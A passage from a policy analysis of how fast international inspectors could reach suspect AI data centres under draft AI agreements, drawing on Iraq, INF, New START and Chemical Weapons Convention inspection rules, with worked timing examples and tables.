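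The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC that December, partly to make the inspectors more independent. UNMOVIC's staff in Baghdad were UN employees, apart from the aircrews and the New Zealand and Swiss personnel. The inspectors still needed help finding undeclared sites, and about a dozen governments supplied information. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* records allegations that governments withheld some usable intelligence from them. An inspectorate that limits its ties to national agencies may therefore be able to reach any building in two hours but know less about which ones to inspect.

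Inspectors' travel rights add to a host's suspicion because aircraft, encrypted radios, unsearched baggage and freedom to drive anywhere are as useful to spies as to inspectors. Iraq had to grant these rights anyway, but a state that can refuse will want to know who employs the people using them.

### What states have accepted without coercion

Blix told the Security Council that prompt access had caused far fewer problems than in UNSCOM's time, and that this "may well be due to the strong outside pressure", according to the text on Al-Bab. American and British forces were then gathering for an invasion.

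Several parts of the system did not depend on that pressure, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Where states have accepted it voluntarily | What Iraq also had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Office in the country | Canada and Japan, for the IAEA | Further offices wherever inspectors wanted them |
| Inspectors living in the country | American and Soviet missile factories, under the INF Treaty and START I | Freedom to go to any other site |
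| Inspectorate's own aircraft | New START, on agreed aircraft types and routes | Free use of aircraft inside the country |
| Visits without notice | Some routine IAEA inspections of declared sites | Visits without notice to undeclared sites |
| Choice of inspectors | Treaties that limit the grounds for objection | No right to object at all |

Bahrain and Cyprus also hosted the inspectors' bases by consent. El Salvador agreed in 1991 to a UN observer mission to verify a human rights agreement, so resident verification isn't confined to weapons or to defeated states. The Open Skies Treaty let foreign observation aircraft fly over its members' territory, but only with notice and an agreed flight plan. No state has voluntarily given an inspectorate the combination of powers that inspectors had in Iraq, where they could fly or drive to any building and stop all traffic around it.

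States have accepted the arrangements that save the most time. A host could agree to an office in the country and still limit unannounced visits to a list of declared sites, which inspectors would only have to drive to. Force was needed mainly to give inspectors the power to reach places that Iraq had not declared.

Living in the country exposes inspectors to risks that visitors can avoid. In September 1991 Iraq kept a team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand over documents. UNMOVIC withdrew all its international staff on 18 March 2003, the day after its last inspections and the day before the war began, according to *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003). Iraq cooperated fully with the departure.

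## What draft AI agreements say about getting inspectors to a site

Two draft agreements on AI would have states voluntarily accept inspections of undeclared buildings, which Iraq accepted only after losing a war. Both aim to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until it is safe to do so. One is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. The other, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is an undated text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and they offer it as an illustration.

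Both drafts measure computing power in units of one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. A state would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a declared and monitored data centre. Inspectors would use challenge inspections to look for hidden clusters or AI work.

### Who can order an inspection

The table compares the drafts' rules for challenge inspections with those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled them.

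| | 2025 paper | Online draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | United States and China at first | 15 | 41 |
| Vote | All members must agree | A majority must approve | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Deadline for the Council | None | Possibly 24 hours | 12 hours |
| Deadline for access | 24 hours after the Council's call | 24 hours after the call | At most 108 hours after landing |
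| Yearly limit in one state | 20 | 20 | None |
| Points of entry, visas, aircraft clearance, equipment | No rules | No rules | Settled in advance |

The paper's rules would let the United States or China veto an inspection on its own territory, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accused state from taking part in the decision. Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement must reflect the two countries' power, and it is hard to imagine either joining without a veto.

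A government that vetoed an inspection might face something worse. The paper lets a state with credible evidence of forbidden AI work take "Protective Actions", which can include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The veto would also block the easiest way to clear up a false suspicion.

The online draft gives no member a veto, although the five permanent members of the UN Security Council have guaranteed seats. Its Article X requires approval by "a majority of the Executive Council", which suggests eight votes out of 15. Another article mentions only a majority and sets the quorum at two-thirds, so six votes would be enough if ten members attended and only their votes counted.

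It is also unclear how long the Council could take to decide. The online draft calls for a vote if members can't reach consensus within 24 hours, but the clause refers to accepting or rejecting "changes", so it may not cover inspections. Both drafts let the Council respond to a request by asking for more information, and neither limits how often it can do so.

An accuser may also begin by asking the accused state for an explanation. That state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The accuser has good reason to skip this step, because the question would warn the accused state.

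The drafters wanted decisions within hours or days so that states would wait for a ruling before taking protective action. If the Council has no deadline, states have less reason to wait.

### Twenty-four hours to open the gate

Once the Council calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to grant access to the site, but this duty does not cover getting the inspectors there. Suppose the Council calls for an inspection at noon on Monday and the state unlocks the gate at noon on Tuesday, but the inspectors have to wait for visas and do not arrive until Thursday evening. The state can say that it met the deadline, even though the site has had more than three days' warning.

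On a stricter reading, the state would have to do whatever was needed to get inspectors inside by Tuesday noon, including issuing visas and clearing their aircraft. The drafts would be better if they stated this duty explicitly. Even then, countries along the route would have no duty to let the team through, and airport officials would have no agreed list of instruments to admit.

During the wait, the drafts let other states watch the site and let officials inspect any people or vehicles leaving it. This goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which doesn't let inspectors search people who leave. Searching people would be useful at a data centre, where somebody could walk out with a storage drive in a pocket.

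But the officials have to be near the site already. The paper allows "officials from a Party" to do the searching, and the inspected state is a party, so its own police would qualify. And no one at the gate can stop an operator inside from deleting files.

Under the paper's rules, American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present to approve each medium-sized training run, the heavy computation that produces an AI model. Inspectors already in the country for this work could drive to a suspected site nearby, as UNMOVIC's inspectors did from Mosul, but the draft does not give them the right to leave their posts to do so.

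### Approval that a state can take back

Both drafts require the inspected state and the requesting state to each approve the inspection team. The inspectorate keeps lists of approved inspectors, so most approvals should be settled in advance. However, the drafts set no deadline for responding to a proposed inspector, do not treat silence as acceptance, and do not stop a state from later withdrawing its approval.

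A state that had approved 40 inspectors could therefore withdraw its approval of 35 an hour after the Council's call. It could still offer access within 24 hours, knowing that too few approved inspectors remained to form a team. A court might later find that the state had acted in bad faith, but the ruling would come too late to get inspectors in within the 24 hours. Governments may use such a right, as Iran did in 2023 when it removed experienced nuclear inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention prevents such withdrawals by freezing the team once the state has received notice.

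Double approval also shrinks the pool of inspectors. If the inspectorate proposes 60 people, the accused state rejects 20 and the requesting state rejects 25, as few as 15 may be left. If the Council acts on the inspectorate's own analysis, there may be no requesting state to give the second approval.

Unlike New START, both drafts also fail to specify whether an inspection counts towards the yearly limit if a delay keeps the team from reaching the site.

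### The twelve-hour airport rule

The drafts' only rule about the inspectors' journey is in their articles on declared data centres. These centres must be accessible to inspection, which "may include, for instance," a team being able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

The wording makes this an example rather than a firm requirement. It also concerns declared data centres, while a challenge inspection may go to a building that a state has kept off the register. An airport with international flights is not a point of entry in the treaty sense, because nobody has promised to admit inspectors there.

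The idea is still promising because the drafts already require states to move small clusters into a limited number of facilities, which could be near an airport, whereas a government can't easily move a missile base. If the airport has scheduled flights, a team with visas and light equipment also wouldn't need a special aircraft or clearance for one.

Whistleblowers get more help with travel than inspectors do. States must give whistleblowers safe-conduct travel documents and arrange secure transit. These measures are evidently meant to keep a person with important evidence from getting stuck at a border, but the inspectors who would go and check that evidence do not get the same protection.

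The omission is understandable, since the drafts leave many details to annexes. But the drafters usually noted in brackets where they planned an annex, for example on chip factories or the destruction of chips, and they included no such note for inspectors' travel. They took the right to a challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but left out the part of its annex on getting inspectors to the site. Much of that part could be copied with few changes.

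### Inspectors needed on the first day

The paper's timetable for bringing existing chips under control makes the lack of travel rules more serious. International personnel are to go to major data centres on the day the agreement takes effect, to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. An agreement on this timetable would need its inspector lists and visas ready before that day, whereas New START allowed 60 days after it took effect. The paper lists training staff and installing security equipment among the preparations, but not visas.

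By day 10, the inspectorate is to investigate every site with unusually high electricity use. Scher and colleagues suggest this might mean visiting all aluminium smelters, in case one has become a secret data centre. If those visits counted as challenge inspections, a large country could reach its yearly limit of 20 in under two weeks.

The paper also calculates how quickly clusters of different sizes could complete a training run of 10²⁴ calculations, the size above which it proposes banning training.

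| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach the banned size | When authorities should have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass the limit before inspectors had left for the site, and one of 10,000 could pass it about four hours after the deadline for access. Inspectors who set out after an alarm could look for evidence of such a run but probably couldn't stop it. They would have a much better chance of stopping a run on a hidden cluster of 1,000, which would need 12 days to pass the limit. Large clusters therefore need monitoring that is already in place when a run begins. They are also the easiest to find, because their buildings and power lines show up in satellite images.

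### What remote monitoring would leave for inspectors

Several other proposals also rely mainly on continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices attached from outside to intercept the data passing between chips or measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

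On-site inspection is not a separate layer in this scheme, but people would still have to travel, for instance to install the outside devices and possibly to interview staff in person. Most of these trips could be planned weeks ahead, so a slow visa would be inconvenient but would not put the evidence at risk.

Much of the verification technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the layers built on chips and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the methods they survey need years of research. They add that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology, and think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and setting up cameras immediately.

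On-site inspection requires no new inventions, but it could not start immediately because inspectors would still need permission to enter the country. An agreement made soon would depend most on inspectors' travel while its travel arrangements were still new.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the steps in the opposite order. He proposes an international AI agency that would develop in five phases. It would try out remote monitoring in the fourth phase, and data centre audits and inspections in the fifth. The inspectors would check that nobody had tampered with the chip features that the monitoring relies on. States may find this order easier to accept, but for a time the agency would rely on devices that its own staff had not examined.

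Belfield also suggests encouraging states to cooperate by letting only countries whose rules the agency had certified import the most advanced chips. An agency with that power could require countries to issue visas to inspectors, name airports of entry and supply aircraft clearance numbers before it certified them. The OPCW has no comparable penalty for the many members that have never supplied a clearance number.

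### Who has inspected in past treaties

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) uses it to study who carries out inspections. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases, and inspectors from an international organisation appeared in 4.9 per cent. In treaties with more members, international inspectors appeared in 47.4 per cent of cases.

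The paper concludes that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, because hundreds of states could not easily organise inspections of one another. The figures give this some support, although international inspectors accounted for slightly less than half the cases even in the larger treaties. The figures also cover only what negotiators chose and don't measure how well it worked.

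The two drafts fit this pattern fairly well. The online draft has a 15-member Council and assigns challenge inspections to officials of a new international agency. The paper starts with a two-member Council and relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors. Two governments can arrange visas for each other's inspectors with one exchange of lists, as Washington and Moscow did, but an international agency needs visas from every member.

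Staff turnover could make those lists hard to maintain. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors could keep leaving for industry, and each replacement would need new approvals and visas. Borrowing engineers from companies would fill the gaps, but a state could reasonably reject an engineer who might return to a competitor of its own firms.

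### Inspections without an accuser

International inspectorates also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The paper therefore proposes a global network that would gather data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, backed up by on-site inspections. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, without any state having to make an accusation.

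They argue that states tend not to request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. Syria, which had Russia's support, fits that explanation. But no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection of any country under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so protectors can't be the whole reason.

An automatic trigger would remove the Council's delay and its vetoes, but it would not speed up visas or flights. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave access rules and trigger sensitivity for later work. False alarms could become a burden. If a country had 200 monitored sites and each set off a false alarm once every five years, inspectors would have to make 40 trips a year, twice the limit in the two drafts. But frequent trips would keep the travel arrangements in working order.

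Remote monitoring also can't detect a cluster that has no monitoring device attached. Whistleblowers, intelligence or electricity records may point to such a site, but inspectors still have to go there. Good monitoring would therefore reduce the number of urgent journeys, but the remaining ones would be to the places where a state had the most to hide.

The 2025 paper would make the inspectors' speed matter less at declared data centres by requiring operators to switch off their chips if the inspectorate cannot get enough assurance about how the chips are being used. A state that held up a visa would then lose computing time every day until the inspectors arrived. But each member of the Council can veto the inspectorate's decisions, so the United States and China could each keep their own chips running.

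## How fast an AI inspectorate could reach a data centre

Neither of the draft AI agreements specifies how inspectors would travel, so an AI inspectorate would have to borrow its travel rules from earlier inspections. The table compares those inspections at the shortest notice their rules allow. Time to site is measured from the notification, or from the request for an inspection if a council has to consider it first.

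| Inspection | Advance notice | Site designation | Transfer limit | Time to site | Site warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty and START I | 16 hours | 4 to 24 hours after landing | 9 hours from designation | 29 to 49 hours | 9 hours |
| New START | 32 hours | Within 4 hours of landing | 24 hours from designation | Up to 60 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | 12 hours | At least 12 hours before landing | 24 or 36 hours from landing | About 14 to 48 hours | About 14 to 48 hours |
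| OPCW mission to Douma, as it happened | 4 days | Known from the start | None | 11 days | 11 days |
| Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 hours | In the request | 36 hours from landing | Up to 180 hours | Up to 180 hours |
| Unannounced IAEA inspection by a team already in the country | None | At the gate | None | The drive | None |
| UNMOVIC in Iraq | None | At the gate | None | The drive or helicopter flight | None on paper |

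Resident inspectors reached sites fastest. A chemical weapons team flying in could arrive in half the time an INF team needed, but the INF team gave the site less warning.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI inspectorate has its headquarters 9,000 kilometres from the point of entry, roughly the distance from Vienna to Dallas. Its aircraft flies there non-stop at 850 kilometres an hour, which takes 10.6 hours. The team needs six hours to assemble with its equipment, two hours for the entry checks and four for the transfer to the site. Four hours is realistic for at least one large computing hub, Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, which is a four-hour drive from Beijing according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026).

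Suppose there are no standing arrangements, a visa takes 48 hours and flight clearance takes 72. The inspectorate applies for both at once, so the team can leave after 72 hours. It reaches the site after 72 + 10.6 + 2 + 4 = 88.6 hours.

Under Chemical Weapons Convention rules, the team already has visas and a clearance number. The inspectorate must file the flight plan six hours before departure, but the team needs those six hours to assemble anyway. The team lands after 16.6 hours, when the 12 hours' notice has already run out, and reaches the site after 22.6 hours.

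A regional base 1,500 kilometres from the point of entry would cut the flight to 1.8 hours. The team could then land after 7.8 hours, but the notice period would hold it until hour 12, so it would reach the site at hour 18. The base would therefore shorten the whole journey by less than five hours, even though it shortens the flight by almost nine. A base 5,000 kilometres away would get the team there just as soon, because any flight of up to six hours fits within the notice period.

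A resident team needs no flight and no entry checks. If it lives near the point of entry and takes an hour to gather, it reaches the data centre after five hours.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and rounds the results to the nearest hour. The resident team still takes an hour to gather and gives no notice.

| Change | No standing arrangements | Chemical weapons rules | Same rules, regional base | Resident team |
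|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| No advance notice | 89 | 23 | 14 | 5 |
| 32 hours' notice, as in New START | 89 | 38 | 38 | 5 |
| Visiting team takes 24 hours to assemble | 89 | 41 | 32 | 5 |
| Transfer takes 12 hours | 97 | 31 | 26 | 13 |
| Visas take 15 days | 377 | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| A council takes 24 hours to approve | 113 | 47 | 42 | 29 |

A regional base is useless if the notice period is long. A slow council affects the resident team most proportionally, increasing its time to reach a site almost sixfold, so there is little point in paying for resident inspectors if they have to wait a day for permission to set out.

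The notice rule would also need rewriting for resident inspectors, because it requires notice a set number of hours before a team lands, and residents would already be in the country. If the host could insist on 12 hours' notice before they set off, they would take 16 hours to reach the data centre, only two hours less than a team from the regional base.

These figures hold only if the host drives the inspectors to the site promptly. If the host took the full 36 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for an undeclared site, the team from headquarters would arrive after 53 hours.

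If the inspectorate names the site in the notification, the site has 23 hours' warning of a team from headquarters. If it names the site only after the entry checks, the warning falls to four hours, wherever the team comes from. This costs nothing and shortens the warning more than a regional base would.

Inspectors gain nothing by naming the site late if the government has only one hidden cluster, because it can start emptying that cluster as soon as the notification arrives. In that case, only a faster journey helps.

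### Where the data centres are

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *data centers* covers 99 large AI sites, including 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts and has the computing power of almost 1.5 million H100 chips.

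Washington Dulles, the American point of entry for chemical weapons inspectors in 2006, would suit the sites in Virginia. Dallas is about 1,900 kilometres from Dulles, too far to drive within the convention's 12-hour limit, so the host would have to fly the team there. If Dallas were a point of entry too, inspectors could land much closer to the sites in Texas.

The best choice of airports will change as companies build data centres. By 2028 the largest site is likely to be in Wisconsin, with others of more than 1,500 megawatts in Indiana and New Mexico, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). An agreement could require each state to review its points of entry every year against the register of declared data centres.

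China is moving computing from its crowded eastern cities to western regions with more space and cheap green energy, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026). Distance from the capital need not slow inspectors down much. Ulanqab is more than 240 kilometres from Beijing but only about 100 minutes away by high-speed train, according to People's Daily Online's *Grassland city in N China's Inner Mongolia transforms into an AI computing hub* (2026). Inspectors could save an hour or more by taking the train, if their hosts allow it.

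The airport at Hohhot, the regional capital, is a little over 100 kilometres west of Ulanqab and could serve as the point of entry for two large sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that one campus in Ulanqab has the computing power of 123,000 H100s, and the campus's operator says it handles AI training. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei site near Hohhot at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

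Hubs like Ulanqab also help inspectors keep their destination secret. Zhang (2026) reported in *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub* that companies had signed up for 109 computing projects in one development zone there, and that the city had 460,000 server racks in operation. An official who saw inspectors on the road to Ulanqab would not know which of many buildings they meant to visit. But the operators could still warn one another, and a campus may have buildings several kilometres apart. The agreement should therefore count the team as having arrived when it reaches the building it has chosen, not the outer gate.

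Some large sites are in third countries. Epoch AI's list includes two in Malaysia, near the border with Singapore. An agreement between the United States and China alone would not get inspectors into Malaysia, because Malaysia would also have to consent. Inspections under the INF Treaty likewise needed the consent of the European countries where American missiles were based.

These lists give little indication of where a hidden cluster might be. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the sites it tracked held 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. It generally looks for sites that will reach about 100 megawatts, with a lower threshold outside the United States. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only one or two megawatts and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors therefore need points of entry from which they can reach the whole country, as the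 Chemical Weapons Convention requires, and not only the known hubs.

### What the inspectors would carry

Arms control inspectors have often used simple tools. The START I equipment list, in the US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, begins with five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones for each American team.

The first AI inspectors could also bring little equipment, since Scher and Thiergart propose starting with chip counts and cameras. They might add a thermal camera and a meter to check the building's power supply. All of this fits in ordinary luggage, so the team could take a scheduled flight and would not need an aircraft clearance.

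If one suitable flight leaves each day, a team with standing visas would be ready at hour 6 and reach the site between hours 23 and 47, depending on the timetable. Without standing visas, the team would have to wait until hour 48 to leave and would arrive between hours 65 and 89. Standing visas therefore matter more than aircraft clearance numbers for light inspections. The inspectorate would still want the right to use its own aircraft, because airlines can suspend a route, as happened between Russia and the United States in 2022.

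Later equipment could be harder to move. Besides monitoring devices, inspectors might bring "trusted clusters", Baker and colleagues' term for small groups of computers that both sides have secured, to rerun part of a declared computation.

Export controls could delay this equipment more than airport checks would. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. A trusted cluster containing such chips might need an American licence before the inspectorate could take it to China, and licences usually take weeks. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts approved equipment from customs duties and limits the host's right to refuse it, but those rules do not bind the exporting country. An AI agreement would need a standing licence for listed equipment, or trusted clusters already installed in each country.

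Two hours should be enough to check a measuring tape or a camera against its description, but not to establish that a laptop contains no hidden transmitter. The inspectorate could therefore bring two identical devices and let the host choose one to keep and take apart, while the inspectors use the other. If the host found something, it could object to that model before the next inspection.

The list of approved equipment would also need frequent changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, which would mean continually revising inspection procedures. If all the members had to approve every new instrument, inspectors might arrive with tools designed for chips that operators had already replaced.

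An AI inspectorate should not copy the chemical weapons rule on hiding computer data. During a challenge inspection, the host may cover computers, log off its systems and turn off devices that display data, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. This protects secrets unrelated to the inspection at a chemical plant, but in a data centre it could hide the activity the inspectors came to check. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has covered is not part of a violation, which would be hard to do with the screens off. An AI agreement could let operators hide code and model data while requiring them to leave the chips running and the power meters visible.

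### How few inspectors there may be

The six-hour assembly time depends on inspectors being on call. If a team has eight members (the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* gives a limit of ten) and each inspector is on call one week in three, every base needs 24 inspectors. The OPCW has about 100, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, so an AI inspectorate of that size could staff four bases, including its headquarters. Inspectors could not make routine visits while on call.

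Leading AI engineers may be hard to recruit as inspectors, since AI companies pay several times what international inspectors earn. But not every inspector needs that expertise. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says states could use physical inspection now, though it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The review also cites Brundage and colleagues, who propose a framework for AI audits. Its highest level of assurance requires short-notice inspections, destructive testing of hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception, and they judge that level not yet feasible. Technicians could therefore start counting chips long before anyone could staff an inspectorate able to detect determined deception.

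A few specialists could support several teams from headquarters. The chemical weapons rules on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site let inspectors use their own approved equipment to contact headquarters throughout their stay. Under a similar rule, the specialists could advise teams in Texas and Inner Mongolia on the same day. A data centre's operator would worry that secrets might leak through this connection, so the agreement might allow only voice calls, or text that an escort could read before the inspectors sent it.

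### What each arrangement would be worth

An agreed list of inspectors comes first, because visas depend on it. All the times in the example assume that the state accepted the team long before the inspection. An inspector who isn't on the list may have to wait weeks. The main drawback of a list is the vetting it requires, and the main risk for an AI inspectorate is that too few experts pass.

Adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on inspectors from the accusing and accused states would shrink the pool of inspectors further. If the United States accused China, the ban would exclude every American and Chinese inspector, and companies in those two countries probably employ many of the people best able to judge a large training run. By contrast, START I's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required inspectors to be citizens of the inspecting country. An AI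 inspectorate could apply the ban only to the people who enter the site and let a group of specialists of mixed nationality examine their findings in Geneva or Vienna.

Standing visas save 42 hours in the airline example and take little more than consular staff time, but they expire, and a government can revoke them in a dispute. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* provides for visas issued within 48 hours. These don't need to be kept current, but they would be too slow for an AI inspectorate, since 48 hours is twice as long as the whole journey from headquarters. The Protocol also allows visas on arrival, which would be fast enough if the host kept its promise to issue them.

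A clearance number saves 66 hours when the team has visas and uses its own aircraft. Each state can issue one with almost no effort or expense, but about half the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have taken no recorded action on theirs. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring each state to issue its number before the agreement takes effect for that state. States along the route would also need to issue numbers if the aircraft might count as a state aircraft.

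A well-placed point of entry saves time on every visit by a team from abroad, whatever notice the rules require. Each extra airport needs trained escorts and officials who can check equipment. If an airport serves only one or two sites, landing there reveals the destination. Airports near large data-centre hubs avoid that problem.

Regional equipment stores would save little time at first, because the team would still have to wait six hours after filing the flight plan, even if it had nothing to pack. The stores would be more useful for trusted clusters, which could clear customs and export controls before any inspection. The inspectorate would have to protect the stored clusters well. A changed program is much harder to notice than a shortened measuring tape, so inspectors should reinstall the software from their own copy before each use.

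A regional base with its own team needs another 24 inspectors and saves five hours under the 12-hour notice rule. Those inspectors would do more good as residents in a country with many data centres, where they would save 18 hours compared with a team from headquarters. They could also carry out routine work, such as checking seals and cameras. A country with one or two large sites would not justify a resident team.

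### Would resident inspectors be spies?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years to watch what left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A government that would accept resident inspectors at a missile factory might still refuse them near its data centres, because a model is much easier to carry away than a missile. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a thumb-sized drive.

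Resident inspectors also have time to make friends, learn who is in debt and find out which engineers are unhappy. The use of UNSCOM for American eavesdropping shows that intelligence agencies will exploit an inspectorate if they can. The inspectorate is also at risk, because a local AI company could offer an inspector several times their current salary.

The host can limit where resident inspectors travel. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors at the factories could travel no more than 50 kilometres from the site, and only for leisure and with permission. AI inspectors could live in a city near several data centres and enter one only for an inspection. They would not need accounts on the data centre's computers. The host could supply the cameras and take the photographs, as it did under New START. The Test-Ban Treaty goes further and would let the host examine all the inspectors' photographs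 and measurements, and keep photographs of sensitive places unrelated to the inspection.

These limits would also make inspections less revealing. Scher and colleagues suggest that more sensitive facilities might have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. A resident team could then see least at the data centres that matter most. Even so, inspectors outside the building could measure its heat and compare its power use with the operator's declaration.

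The objection is strong against residents who can go wherever they like, as they could in Iraq, but much weaker against a small office whose staff the host has vetted and can track. Visiting inspectors see the same rooms in a data centre as residents would, so keeping residents out of the country would not protect what is in those rooms. Residents mainly add a counter-intelligence burden outside the site. For the United States and China, which would presumably each want an office in the other's country, that burden may be worth accepting to have inspectors arrive in five hours.

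### Removing racks and deleting logs

Another objection is that travel time hardly matters for AI, because an operator can delete the evidence in minutes. This is true of logs. If the disks are encrypted, destroying the key makes everything on them unreadable within seconds. Overwriting takes longer, but at two gigabytes a second an operator could overwrite a two-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. Inspectors five hours away would arrive too late, as would inspectors delayed at the gate.

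Chips take much longer to remove. The table below uses invented figures: 32 H100s to a rack, ten crews that each need two hours to disconnect and load a rack, and lorries that hold ten racks.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Racks | Lorry loads | Time to remove everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4 | 8 hours |
| 10,000 | 313 | 32 | 64 hours |
| 100,000 | 3,125 | 313 | 26 days |

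Suppose a government has one hidden cluster and starts removing it as soon as it learns that inspectors are coming. If the cluster had 1,000 chips, the government would finish long before a team arrived from headquarters or the regional base. A resident team arriving after five hours would find at least 12 of the 32 racks still there. If the cluster had 10,000 chips, the government could remove about a third of the racks in 23 hours, but all of them in the 89 hours that a team without standing arrangements would need to arrive.

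Fast travel therefore matters most for clusters of between 100 and 100,000 chips. A cluster of 100 could disappear before even resident inspectors arrived, unless they came unannounced, while one of 100,000 would still be there after a week. Ten times as many crews could empty the larger cluster in less than three days, but that would take more than 300 lorry loads, which satellites would have a good chance of detecting.

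An empty building would still have its power connection and cooling equipment, which would be hard to explain in a supposed furniture warehouse. The inspectors could report that someone had probably removed a cluster, though not what it had computed. Moving the chips would also delay the government, because it could not train anything on them until they were reinstalled. Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a finished building at Horinger with AI servers, though a small hidden cluster would take less time.

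Arriving quickly can also help inspectors check records, even though an operator can delete logs before they get there. If the agreement requires operators to preserve their logs, a missing log is itself a breach, so a cheating operator has to forge a replacement. A convincing forgery has to match the electricity company's records, the data held by other sites and what dozens of employees say in separate interviews. An operator might manage that with four days' warning, but with five hours' warning it would probably have to leave a gap or present a poor forgery.
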